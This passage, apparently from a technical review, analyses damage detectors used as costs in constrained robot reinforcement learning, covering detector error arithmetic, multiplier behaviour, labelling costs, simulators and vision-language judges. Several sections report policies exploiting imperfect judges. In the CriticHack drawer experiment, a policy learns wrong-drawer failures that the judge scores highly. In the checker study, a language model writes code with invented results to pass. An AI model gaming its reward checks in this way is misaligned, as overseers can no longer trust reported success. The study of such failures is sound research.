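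The learned cost determines whether the task policy or the recovery policy controls the robot, and is not used as a penalty in the training objective. Over 50 training episodes per task, there were 73% fewer failures on average than in the same training without the predictor and recovery policy. Final rewards were about equal in the wall task and higher in the other two.

The reduction was smaller in simulation, at 44%. The simulated wall task still had about 3,400 episodes with a collision in a million training steps, which could mean thousands of broken glasses if the robot were handling real ones.

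Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same pretrained policies in simulation with a standard multiplier method, which ended with only 8% to 44% of the reward their own method earned. They suspect such methods pull a policy away from what it learned in pretraining. SafeDojo's results suggest this isn't inevitable, though its tasks and training method differ.

The predictor in the real-arm experiments uses object positions tracked by a camera system. Positions are enough to recognise a collision with a wall or a ball out of bounds, but not a crack or a puddle. Li and colleagues name richer vision and touch as future work. A damage detector like those described earlier could in principle supply the failure labels.

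In *Learning Gentle Grasping Using Vision, Sound, and Touch*, Nakahara and Calandra (2025) trained a model on drops and excessive squeezing, but used it to choose grasps rather than to train a policy by reinforcement learning. A robot hand repeatedly picked up a toy that squeaks when squeezed too hard. A program labelled a grasp as too hard if the sound exceeded a set loudness. A separate small model used the finger positions to label whether the toy stayed in the hand for four seconds, and people corrected some of the labels. The robot collected 1,500 grasps in 25 hours.

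The team then trained a network to predict both outcomes for any proposed grasp from camera and touch images. The robot considers many random grasps and chooses by a rule with the same form as constrained reinforcement learning:

maximise P(toy stays in the hand) subject to P(no squeak) > threshold

Stable and gentle grasps were 17% more frequent with this network than with one that used only the camera.

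The labels also show why a penalty for squeezing isn't enough by itself. Of the 973 grasps without a squeak, 609 (63%) failed to hold the toy, compared with 142 of the 527 with a squeak (27%). A policy trained only to avoid the squeak would therefore tend to drop things.

The toy made data collection unusually easy because it gives an audible warning and survives being squeezed. One toy provided 527 examples of excessive force, while an egg would have to be replaced after each example.

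## What detection errors do to a training cost

Developers can use a detector's recall, its false positive rate and the share of episodes in which damage actually occurs to calculate how far its errors shift a training cost. The calculation holds only if the error rates stay the same throughout training. Experiments with learned judges of robot success suggest that they often don't, because training changes what the robot does and some behaviour is harder to judge.

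### Measured cost and true damage

Let p be the share of episodes with damage, r the detector's recall and f its false positive rate. The detector flags a share r of the damaged episodes and a share f of the harmless ones, so in total it flags a share

q = r · p + f · (1 − p)

If each flagged episode costs 1, q is the measured cost in the multiplier update. Solving for p gives the true rate of damage:

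p = (q − f) / (r − f)

Without false alarms, the gap between the two is modest. A policy that exactly meets a 1% budget under a detector with a recall of 0.73 really causes damage in 0.01/0.73, or 1.4%, of episodes. False alarms make a much bigger difference. The video detector for damaged packages that Mitash and colleagues trained had a recall of 0.73 and a false positive rate of 0.13. If we assume that the robot damages 1% of packages, then

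q = 0.73 × 0.01 + 0.13 × 0.99 = 0.0073 + 0.1287 = 0.136

The detector would flag 13.6% of the packages, and only about 5% of those flags (0.0073/0.136) would be correct. With a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.01, the lowest recall and highest false positive rate that the team says would meet warehouses' needs, it would flag 1.9% of packages and about half of the flags would be correct. The detector's error rates were measured, but the 1% base rate and the results calculated from it were not.

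In principle, the correction recovers the true damage rate, since (0.136 − 0.13)/0.60 = 0.01, but only if f is known very precisely. If the false positive rate in operation were 0.14 instead of 0.13, the detector would flag 14.6% of packages and the formula would give a damage rate of 2.65%. If it were 0.12, the formula would give −0.65%. Mitash and colleagues tested on 10,000 harmless samples, which gives f a margin of error of about ±0.7 percentage points. Dividing by 0.60 makes the margin on p ±1.1 points, which is larger than the damage rate.

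*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to training language models on maths problems, where an automatic checker sometimes accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. The correction improved results with both artificial and real checker errors. However, the corrected reward becomes very noisy when the denominator is small, which happens with a damage detector when its recall is not much higher than its false positive rate.

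The formula assumes that the checker's error rates don't depend on the answer. The paper acknowledges that real checkers violate this assumption, for example when a certain phrase makes a wrong answer more likely to pass. For a robot, the assumption means that the detector misses the same share of accidents and raises the same share of false alarms whether the policy is careless or careful.

### How many episodes it takes to notice an improvement

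Suppose training halves the true rate of damage from 1% to 0.5%. With the warehouse video detector, the share of flagged episodes falls only from 13.6% to 13.3%. To find out how many episodes a developer would need to notice this, we can use the standard approximation for comparing two proportions:

n = 7.85 · [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₁ − q₂)²

Here n is the number of episodes for each of the two policies, and q₁ and q₂ are the shares that the detector flags. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². It corresponds to a test that notices a real improvement of this size 80% of the time and reports a difference between two equally good policies 5% of the time. For the video detector,

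n = 7.85 × (0.1175 + 0.1153) / 0.003² ≈ 203,000

The same sum for a perfect detector is 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0050)/0.005², and for one that just meets the warehouse requirement it is 7.85 × (0.0190 + 0.0145)/0.0047²:

| Detector | Flagged at 1% damage | Flagged at 0.5% damage | Episodes per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00% | 0.50% | 4,700 |
| Recall 0.95, false positive rate 0.01 | 1.94% | 1.47% | 11,900 |
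| Recall 0.73, false positive rate 0.13 | 13.60% | 13.30% | 203,000 |

At 120 attempts per hour, a robot would need about 39 hours for 4,700 episodes and about 70 days without a break for 203,000. In this comparison, one episode carefully checked by a person is worth about 43 episodes scored by the video detector.

The video detector's disadvantage grows as the policy improves. Noticing the next halving, from 0.5% to 0.25%, takes about 9,400 episodes with a perfect detector, twice as many as the previous halving. With the video detector it takes about 800,000, four times as many as the previous halving, because false alarms stay just as frequent while the difference between the policies shrinks.

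Reinforcement learning doesn't need every update to be statistically significant, because small noisy steps can add up to a real improvement over a long run. Still, the multiplier update uses the same flags. In a batch of 1,000 episodes, chance alone typically moves the video detector's measured cost by about 1.1 percentage points, nearly four times as much as halving the damage would. Correcting the cost with the formula doesn't reduce this noise, because it divides both the chance variation and the effect of real damage by 0.60.

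### The false alarm floor

The formula for the measured cost can also be written as

q = f + (r − f) · p

As long as recall is higher than the false positive rate, q can't fall below f, even if the robot never damages anything. So a policy can't meet a budget below f by causing less damage. With a budget of 1% and a false positive rate of 13%, each update would add K × (0.13 − 0.01) = 0.12K to the multiplier of a policy that causes no damage. After 100 updates, the multiplier would have risen by 12K and would still be rising.

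*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) gives the usual mathematical guarantee for the multiplier method. The guarantee depends on a Slater-type condition, which roughly means that at least one policy must meet the budget with room to spare. If the budget is below the false alarm floor, no such policy exists unless some policy can lower the false alarm rate itself.

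If false alarms are completely random, the policy can't do anything about them. The training objective is then

J − λq = J − λf − λ(r − f) · p

The term λf is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is best. But as λ keeps growing, so does the weight λ(r − f) on real damage. Eventually the task reward hardly matters, and a policy that does nothing scores higher than one that breaks something once in a thousand attempts.

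In practice, false alarms usually depend on what the robot does. When they do, the rising multiplier pushes the policy to avoid whatever sets off the detector. Suppose 40% of the packages are plastic bags, and the detector wrongly flags 30% of harmless bags but only 2% of harmless boxes. (These invented rates average about 13%.) If 1% of packages of both kinds get damaged, the measured cost is 13.8%. Preventing all damage would lower it by 0.6 percentage points, whereas leaving every bag in the container would lower it by 11. Training would favour a robot that refuses bags over one that handles them gently.

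A developer could raise the budget to allow for the floor. Limiting true damage to 1% with the warehouse detector would require a measured budget of 0.13 + 0.60 × 0.01 = 13.6%. Setting this budget again requires knowing f to within a fraction of a percentage point, and f changes if the policy learns to avoid bags. A robot that refuses bags would be so far below the new budget that it could damage many boxes without exceeding it. Capping the multiplier would stop it from climbing, but the cap would then act as a fixed weight chosen by hand.

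A detector that checks every step can have a high floor even if its error rate sounds tiny. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 200-step episode is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 0.18

If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of steps, and these errors are independent, 18% of harmless 200-step episodes would count as damaged. To keep this below 1%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.005%, or one false alarm in 20,000 steps. Real errors tend to cluster, so they affect fewer episodes. If each false alarm lasted ten steps on average, the same 0.1% of steps would affect only about 2% of episodes.

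Requiring several flags in a row also removes isolated errors. The delay caused problems for a finger that had to stop a slip, but it doesn't matter when scoring a finished recording. However, this rule would miss damage that the detector can recognise for only one step. A cost that uses the highest scores in an episode, as in *SafeDojo*, has a similar floor, because it picks out the steps where the detector's errors were largest.

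### When nothing broke but the cost still varies

*SafeDojo* subtracts the group's average cost from each attempt's cost and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This magnifies the detector's errors if no attempt in the group did any harm.

For example, suppose none of 16 attempts does any damage, and the detector gives 15 of them a score of 0.02 and the last one 0.03. The average is 0.0206 and the standard deviation is 0.0025. The last attempt therefore gets a cost advantage of (0.03 − 0.0206)/0.0025 = 3.75, and the others get −0.25. If the last attempt had smashed a glass and scored 0.92, its cost advantage would also have been 3.75. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which deals with recommendation systems, derives this for any group size. In a group of eight, a single attempt that differs from the rest gets 2.47 and the others −0.35, however small the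 difference. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, but this helps only if the detector's noise is smaller still.)

This matters more when damage is rare. If attempts are independent, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no damage at a base rate of 1% (0.99¹⁶ = 0.85), and 98% contain none at a base rate of 0.1%. If the detector outputs a graded score, each of these groups affects the policy as strongly as a group with a broken glass. SafeDojo's starting policy collided with the obstacle in about a third of its test episodes, so most of its groups probably contained real differences in cost. The method may work less well for damage that happens once in a hundred attempts.

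With yes-or-no flags, a group with no flags has no spread and adds nothing to the cost signal. But at a false positive rate of 13%, 89% of harmless groups would contain at least one false flag, and at 1%, about 15% would. The correction for q doesn't help here either. Cai and colleagues point out that it only shifts and rescales the scores, and that subtracting the average and dividing by the spread cancels both changes.

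Studies of language models support the argument. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives that the noise in an update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards in its group. In experiments in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), training worked better without the division when the rewards were noisy and differed little. When the rewards were noise-free and mostly zero, the division made little difference.

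One remedy is to subtract the group's average without dividing by the group's spread. Another is to divide by the spread over the whole batch. A difference of 0.01 then stays small as long as some other group in the batch contains a real accident.

Constrained training complicates the choice, however. If a program subtracts the weighted cost from the reward and divides the result by its spread, a tiny difference in cost usually stays tiny beside a difference in reward. But *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), whose approach inspired SafeDojo's, reports that this distorts the weight the multiplier is supposed to give to the cost. It instead standardises reward and cost separately before combining them, which preserves the multiplier's weight but gives the detector's noise full weight. Setting a minimum for the cost's standard deviation, at about the detector's usual noise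 level, might be a reasonable compromise, but it would need testing.

### Misses that depend on behaviour

If the error rates are constant, q rises with p, so a policy that causes less damage always has a lower measured cost on average. Training may still be slow, and the multiplier may be wrong. This relationship no longer holds if the policy can influence how likely a miss is.

Take an invented robot that carries cups across a kitchen. Its camera covers the table but not the floor behind it. The detector catches 90% of drops in view and none out of view, and never raises a false alarm:

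| Route | Drops in view | Drops out of view | True drop rate | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the middle of the table | 2% | 0% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Along the far edge | 1% | 5% | 6% | 0.9% |

With a budget of 1%, only the route with three times as many drops is acceptable. The correction formula doesn't reveal the problem, because a developer who measured a recall of 0.9 on the first route and applied it to the second would calculate a drop rate of 1% for the second.

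Robots can exploit a learned classifier. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) describes how a policy trained on a success classifier can reach situations unlike any in the classifier's training data and have the classifier wrongly label them as successes. Preventing this from the start would require examples of failure from every situation the robot could reach.

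Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured such an effect on a real robot. They fine-tuned a policy in simulation to open the middle one of several drawers, with a reward from Robometer, a model that scores robot attempts from camera images. Another version used the simulator's own measure of whether the task was complete. They then ran the policies on a Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row:

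| Training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Reward from Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Reward from the simulator | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Two common checks would have missed the problem. The success rate went up during training, and Robometer separated successes from failures well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.85. But most failures in that test were attempts that made little progress, which are easy to recognise. The ROC-AUC for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures was 0.54, hardly better than guessing.

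According to Luo and colleagues, the increase occurs because, under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it competes with. In simulation, Robometer's average reward was 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, 0.64 for successes and 0.32 across all attempts. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. Opening the wrong drawer usually does no damage, but the same reasoning should apply to a spill that the detector misses.

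### Error rates that change without exploitation

A detector's recall can also fall when the policy never trains on its output. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated arm placed a cube in a tray. A vision-language model judged from a camera image whether each attempt had succeeded, but the policy trained only on the simulator's correct labels.

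One kind of failure was a "hover", in which the gripper never lets go of the cube. The failure is obvious when the cube is above the rim of the tray, but when the cube is lower, the rim can hide the gap underneath it from a low camera. In a separate test, the judge wrongly accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it.

| | Untrained policy | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
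| Hovers, share of all attempts | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Hovers that the judge accepted | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Accepted hovers, share of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The trained policy was much better, and the judge missed far fewer failures in total. But the judge's recall for hovers fell from 69% to 50%, because the remaining hovers were more often below the rim. If a developer had assumed that recall stayed at 69% and that there were no false alarms, the correction formula would have given a hover rate of 1.3% instead of the actual 1.8%.

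About half of the fall in recall came from how the team fitted the policy to its data, and occurred even when they fitted it to all attempts, good and bad. The policy was also a simple script with a few adjustable numbers, and only 175 hovers were left to judge during training. So the size of the effect may not carry over to a VLA. But the result shows that a detector can get worse at catching the remaining accidents while the robot gets safer.

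In another experiment, Guan and colleagues did train on the judge's verdicts, and tested whether it matters which attempts the judge gets wrong. For comparison, they also trained on shuffled verdicts. In each round, they shuffled the verdicts among the truly successful attempts and, separately, among the true failures, which kept the number of errors the same but made it random which attempts were misjudged. In one setting, the final policy put the cube down behind the tray in 15.4% of attempts when trained on the real verdicts, and in 1.2% when trained on the shuffled ones. The real verdicts clearly produced more failures than the shuffled ones in four of eight settings, and the difference was small or uncertain in the other four.

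*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in language models learning arithmetic. Moderate random errors in the answer checker slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. When the checker instead accepted every answer that contained the word "python", the model learned to write code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. Such a collapse could happen even if the checker wrongly accepted very few answers at the start of training.

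Accepting a wrong answer corresponds to missing damage, and rejecting a correct one corresponds to a false alarm. In these experiments, false rejections only slowed training, even when they were systematic. But the experiments had no cost budget, so there was no multiplier that false rejections could keep raising.

### Retraining and rechecking the detector

The usual remedy for exploitation is to keep adding examples from the current policy to the detector's training data. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, a person labels a modest number of situations during training. If the robot starts dropping cups behind the table, some of those drops become training examples, provided the person can see them.

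Each retraining also changes r and f. If the measured cost falls after an update, the policy may be causing fewer accidents, or the detector may be less likely to flag the same behavior. Developers can distinguish the two by scoring the same recordings with the old and new detectors. They also need some recordings of the current policy, rather than the original one, that were never used for training. Otherwise, they will miss the kind of change that Guan and colleagues found.

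Checking only the flagged episodes would reveal false alarms but no misses, so people also have to check a random sample of unflagged episodes. When damage is rare, that sample has to be large. At a base rate of 1%, about one in 320 packages that the warehouse video detector left unflagged would be damaged. For a detector that just meets the requirement, it would be about one in 2,000. A person could watch hundreds of recordings without finding a miss, and so learn little about recall.

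Luo and colleagues propose a check to run before training. A developer runs the initial policy, labels the outcomes, and compares the average reward of each undesirable outcome with that of competing attempts. This takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in one of their training runs. The check's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, although they made two of them only after training.

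For a damage detector, the developer would score each kind of damage separately, using the reward minus the weighted cost. If spills of clear water scored above average, training would probably make them more common. However, if accidents occur in 1% of attempts, 512 attempts would include only about five, and none of a kind that the initial policy never causes.

If the check reveals a problem, training more gently doesn't solve it. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-drawer failures increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point, so stopping early reduces these failures but doesn't prevent them. Making the detector stricter can also make the policy worse. In one of Guan and colleagues' settings, a very strict threshold rejected about two-thirds of the real successes in a test set, and the final policy's success rate fell from 91.4% to 72.8%.

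Adding a second camera view worked better. When the judge had to accept an attempt from both views, the final success rate was between 93.8% and 97.4% in all eight settings, close to the 97.0% reached with the simulator's labels. For the robot that drops cups behind the table, the second camera would need to see the floor.

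## What the labels cost and cheaper ways to get them

A team needs recordings of damage to train a damage detector, and more of them whenever the policy changes. Somebody has to find or cause each accident, clean up after it and label what happened. Simulators, pretrained models and choosing more carefully which episodes to watch can reduce this work, but each introduces different errors into the labels.

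### Waiting for accidents or staging them

Suppose a team wants 150 recordings of spills, as many as Nakamura and colleagues staged with their bag of sweets, and its robot spills something in 1% of ordinary episodes. The team should expect to need

150 / 0.01 = 15,000 episodes

although chance could make it anything from about 12,600 to 17,400. At 30 seconds per episode, this takes 125 hours of robot time, and a person watching at normal speed would need just as long. At seven seconds per recording, the pace at which the sweets were labelled, watching would take 29 hours. If damage were as rare as with Amazon's stowing robot (0.24%), the team would need more than 60,000 episodes.

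Staging the same 150 spills is much faster because the team skips the 14,850 harmless episodes in between. If each attempt takes 30 seconds and wiping the table and refilling the cup takes two minutes, the team needs a little over six hours. The team still needs harmless recordings to measure false alarms, but a robot that is already at work produces them anyway. Staging doesn't save any cups or glasses, since 150 breakages destroy 150 objects either way.

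Staged accidents may also look different from real ones. *FailBench* combines 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources, and three-quarters of its failures occurred naturally. It warns that a detector can score well on constructed failures by recognising traces of how they were made. Guardian, the model that Pacaud and colleagues trained on artificial failures, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on their own set of edited recordings. On the eleven sources from other groups, it averaged 0.60, slightly below the 0.64 of the general-purpose model it was built from.

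The exact moment of damage is harder to label than whether anything was damaged. Unlike spilled sweets, a crack in the base of a glass may not show until someone picks the glass up, and by then an annotator can only guess which contact caused it.

### How the cases compare

The table lists the examples of damage, or of events that can lead to it, in the main datasets discussed so far.

| Case | Examples | Who or what labelled them | Staged? | Label covers |
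|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip (Jian and colleagues) | About 336,000 frames | Motorised test stand | Yes | Each frame |
| Tabletop accidents (Inceoglu and colleagues) | 150 recordings | The team | Probably | Whole action |
| Breaking glass (DCASE 2017) | 139 sounds | People trimmed them, a program inserted them | No, shared online | Moment within a clip |
| Floor spills (Yeghiyan and colleagues) | 2,000 images | The team | Yes | Single image |
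| Spilled sweets (Nakamura and colleagues) | 150 recordings | Lead author | Yes | Each frame, from one mark |
| Squeezed or dropped toy (Nakahara and Calandra) | 527 squeaks, 751 drops | Programs, with some corrections by people | No, robot's own attempts | Whole grasp |
| Obstacle contact (*SafeDojo*) | 3,000 recordings | Simulator | Simulated | Each step |
| Damaged packages (Mitash and colleagues) | 4,070 videos | Technician, then experts | No | Whole video, plus first visible frame |
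| Damage while stowing (Hudson and colleagues) | 244 attempts | People | No | Whole attempt |
| Damaged products (Höfer and colleagues) | 29,316 pictures | Three people per picture | No | Single picture |

The largest sets of frame-by-frame labels come from a test stand and a simulator, neither of which is available to a robot in a real kitchen. Most examples of accidental damage come from warehouses, where robots handle enough goods for rare events to accumulate.

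The labelling time per spill or breakage depends mainly on how many harmless recordings come with it. Nakamura and colleagues spent two and a half hours labelling 1,300 recordings, or one minute per staged spill for 150 spills. By the rough estimate given earlier, the experts who checked the warehouse videos would have spent about 350 hours, or five minutes per damaged package. The warehouse videos showed about 25 harmless activities for each damaged package, compared with about eight harmless recordings per spill in the sweets experiment.

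Some shortcuts have already come up, such as heating or colouring water so that a program can find it, or mixing the sound of breaking glass into other recordings. Each works for one kind of event, whereas a simulator can in principle label many kinds at once.

### Damage in a simulator

Balaji and colleagues provide the most general version so far. Their benchmark, OopsieVerse, contains 32 household tasks, and an add-on called DamageSim calculates the damage. The mechanical formula appeared at the start. DamageSim also has models for heat and liquid, and it combines the three in one health value:

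new health = old health − (mechanical + thermal + fluid damage)

It does this separately for each rigid part of an object. The object's health is the health of its worst part, so a cabinet with a broken door counts as broken even if the rest is intact.

The thermal model subtracts health in proportion to how far an object's temperature lies outside a tolerated range. The fluid model counts the simulated liquid particles touching a part and subtracts health for each one above a limit. For instance, the laptop in the benchmark tolerates up to 50°C and 20 particles. Above those limits it loses 0.1 points per degree and 5 points per particle at every time step. If it is at 60°C and 24 particles of water touch it, it loses

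0.1 × (60 − 50) + 5 × (24 − 20) = 21 points

per step, and its health falls from 100 to zero in five steps. Both models need a simulator that tracks temperature and liquids, so they run in only one of the two simulators that the team supports.

These labels cost nothing per episode, and they cover events that a camera would miss, such as a bottle falling behind furniture. The team used them to discard every demonstration in which any object's health fell below 95. On a counter-wiping task, a policy trained on all the demonstrations always finished, but only 35% of its runs were safe. Filtering the demonstrations raised that share substantially. In another task, a policy trained from scratch without a damage penalty learned to drop a plate to get it to its target quickly. Training with the penalty led to safe placement in over 80% of runs, compared with almost none without it.

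However, the labels' accuracy depends on numbers that someone entered by hand. The wine glass can bear an impact load of 15 newtons, and each newton above that takes 100 points off its health, so a load of 16 newtons destroys it within a single step. For fragile objects, the health value is therefore close to a yes-or-no signal, the kind that made the simulated hand of Huang and colleagues stop touching its block. The beer bottle has the same settings as the wine glass, although a real beer bottle is much sturdier, while the wine bottle can bear 50 newtons.

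Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that their models are approximations and may give the wrong amount of damage, but they consider them accurate enough. Their evidence is indirect, because they never compared health values with what happens to real objects. Their only real-world test is the comparison of two policies mentioned earlier, in which the policy trained on filtered demonstrations had 3 unsafe runs in 20 and the one trained without damage information had 15 in 20.

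That difference is far too large to be chance, and it shows that training on the filtered data led to more careful behaviour. It is little evidence that a glass breaks at 15 newtons, since a much cruder rule that penalized touching any bottle might have had the same effect. The two policies also learned from different demonstrations. In half of the demonstrations, the person steering the simulated robot could see the objects' health on screen, and only the safer policy's data included any of these. A direct test of DamageSim would be to drop a few dozen real glasses from different heights and compare the number that break with the number it predicts.

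The health value is also limited as a training label for camera-based detectors, because DamageSim leaves the physics of the simulation unchanged. A glass with zero health keeps its shape and looks intact unless the user turns on a red tint. A detector trained on such images could learn to recognize a hard impact but not a crack. The problem is smaller for spilled water and toppled bottles, which do look different in the simulator.

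### Vision-language models as labellers

A team could also show its recordings to a pretrained vision-language model and ask whether anything broke. This requires no simulator settings, but the team needs to know how often the model agrees with people. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for spills, drops or breakage. The best available evidence is about whether a robot completed its task.

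*FailBench* tested 13 models on that question. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, and newer models may do better. On recordings where an operator beside the robot had judged each attempt, Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.71 and the open model Gemma 4 reached 0.78. The models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but were close to guessing when it depended on physical contact. None exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where a part may stop just short of its slot. Many kinds of damage are also small and depend on contact, so the assembly result may be the better guide to accuracy on cracks and dents.

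The models mistake failures for successes more often than the reverse. In one household recording, an apple falls from the gripper on the way to a bowl, and the bowl is empty in every later frame. Gemma's output still described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. All 30 recordings from that source show failures, and Gemini detected 12 of them in the main test and 17 in a second run with different settings. A model with this bias would miss accidents when labelling damage.

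Some simple remedies helped a little. Having a model find the relevant part of the image and then judge only that part raised Gemini's average from 0.77 to 0.80. This corrected 223 wrong judgements but made 160 correct ones wrong. A majority vote of the three best models gained about two points at three times the cost. More reasoning is unlikely to help, since Gemma's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its correct ones.

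*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* comes closer to testing for damage. It tests models on single images, pairs of images and short clips, and counts a failure when the robot touches or topples an object it was told to avoid. But the correct answers come from the simulator's records, so the test doesn't measure agreement with people. It also counts harmless contact as a failure. In one example, the model correctly reports a failure because the gripper is holding a forbidden wine bottle, although the bottle is unharmed.

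*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) compares three general-purpose models in three robot case studies, with different inputs and lengths of visual history. The models could warn before unsafe events, but the best set-up depended on the safety objective. Damage labelling mostly requires better handling of rare unsafe situations, which the paper leaves for future work.

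A model with these error rates is more useful for choosing which episodes people should watch than for labelling them by itself. Suppose it finds 70% of spills and wrongly flags 16% of harmless episodes, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.77. In the 15,000 episodes from the first example, it would flag 105 real spills and 2,376 harmless episodes. If the team used these flags directly as labels, 96% of the spill labels would be wrong. If a person checked each flag, the team would get 105 correctly labelled spills for about a sixth of the viewing time. The 45 missed spills would probably not be random, though. If the model tends to miss clear water, the new detector will have few examples of it to learn from.

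### Asking only about unfamiliar episodes

Another way to save viewing time is to skip episodes that resemble ones a person has already labelled. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, used this approach to learn a cost while a policy was training. After each round of practice, an evaluator labels some of the new episodes, the program updates the cost, and the policy trains against it with the multiplier rule.

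To decide which episodes to show the evaluator, the program turns each state into a short code of plus and minus signs, so that similar states usually get the same code. A state is new if its code has never appeared in a labelled episode. The evaluator sees an episode only if it contains enough new states. As the policy stabilizes, fewer episodes qualify, so nobody has to set a schedule for reducing the number of questions.

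The evaluator can label a whole episode as safe or unsafe without marking the moment. The program then copies this label to every step and calculates for each state

share safe = appearances in safe episodes / appearances in all labelled episodes

A state gets a cost of 1 if less than half of the episodes it appears in are safe. Suppose a puddle on the table appears in 60 unsafe episodes and no safe ones. Its safe share is 0, so it correctly gets a cost of 1. If a tilted cup appears in the same 60 unsafe episodes and in 40 safe ones, its safe share is 0.4, so it also gets a cost of 1, although many tilted cups spill nothing.

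With enough data and no labelling errors, the learned cost can therefore be too high but never too low. A policy that meets the budget under the learned cost then also meets it under the true cost, but may be more cautious than necessary. Staging many accidents could make this worse, because ordinary movements would appear in unsafe episodes more often. *TraCeS* (2025) also estimates the cost of individual steps from labels for whole episodes.

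The evaluator was shown about 650 episodes in a task where a simulated swimmer had to stay behind a line, and about 7,900 in one where a simple robot had to reach a goal among obstacles. Labelling every episode would have meant showing it on the order of 10,000. In 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, the policies came within about 80% of the best result obtained with the true cost.

These counts understate the work in the harder tasks. Contact with an obstacle was so brief that whole-episode labels didn't work, so Chirra and colleagues needed a label for every step. At 1,000 steps per episode, 7,900 episodes required 7.9 million labels. No person could have supplied that many, so they came from a script with access to the true cost. Breakage is similarly brief, but a person might need to label each episode only once if the damage stays visible, as it did with the sweets.

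None of the tasks involved a robot arm or camera images. The method selects unusual episodes for labeling, and these aren't always the ones with damage. With images, it could select a familiar scene because a lamp had moved, and miss a cracked glass because the landing was only slightly harder than usual.

Labels collected for one robot may, however, be reusable on another. Chirra and colleagues hid the first robot's movements from the cost model, so the model had to rely on the surroundings. They then used the learned cost to train a four-legged robot without new labels, and that robot did about as well as one trained with the true cost. A spill detector that ignores the arm in the picture might transfer similarly.

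### Why the labels go out of date

Chirra and colleagues found that their cost model was less accurate on unfamiliar episodes, which keep arising as the policy changes. New labels can correct this, but they correct one kind of error better than the other.

The policy goes where the learned cost is too low, which gives the evaluator a chance to label the result, but it avoids places where the cost is too high, so no new recordings show that they are harmless. In the earlier example of plastic bags, a damage detector's false alarms could teach the robot to refuse bags. The robot would then produce no more recordings of bags that arrive intact, and the detector would keep its error. To correct it, a team could have a person steer the robot through some of the tasks it avoids and add those recordings to the labelled data.

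Old labels are still worth keeping. When Chirra and colleagues kept only about the last two rounds of feedback, the policies became too cautious. The researchers suspect that the cost model lost what it had learned about earlier situations, and that the loop just described then preserved the model's mistakes.

### What a small audit can measure

A team that can't afford to relabel everything can still check a sample of the current policy's episodes to estimate the detector's recall and false positive rate for that policy. The correction formula in the previous section uses both numbers.

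If 1% of 15,000 new episodes contain damage, a detector that just meets the warehouse requirement (95% recall and a 1% false positive rate) would flag about 291 episodes, about 143 of them correctly. Checking all the flagged episodes at normal speed would take about two and a half hours and reveal about 148 false alarms. Nearly all the unflagged episodes are harmless, so the team could then estimate the false positive rate at 1%, give or take 0.2 percentage points.

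Recall is much harder to estimate because misses are so rare among unflagged episodes. Suppose a person watches a random 300 of the 14,709 unflagged episodes and finds no damage. At 95% confidence, there could still be about 145 missed accidents among the rest, so the true recall could be as low as 50%. To show that recall is above 90%, the person would have to watch more than 2,500 unflagged episodes without finding a miss. Even with the detector's actual recall of 95%, the chance of finding no misses in that many episodes is only about one in four.

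The auditor's mistakes also matter when misses are this rare. Among 2,500 unflagged episodes, one or two would be real misses. If the auditor wrongly saw damage in one harmless episode in a thousand, the audit would also report two or three false misses, so a second person should check every apparent miss.

Staged accidents give a faster estimate of recall, though someone has to clean up after each one. If the team stages 60 spills and the detector catches 57, recall on spills of that kind is probably between 86% and 99%. But the current policy's accidents may be harder to see than the staged ones, as with the cubes that hovered below the rim of the tray in Guan and colleagues' experiment. The estimate will be more relevant if the team starts from the policy's own recent movements and provokes spills there, for instance by overfilling a cup.
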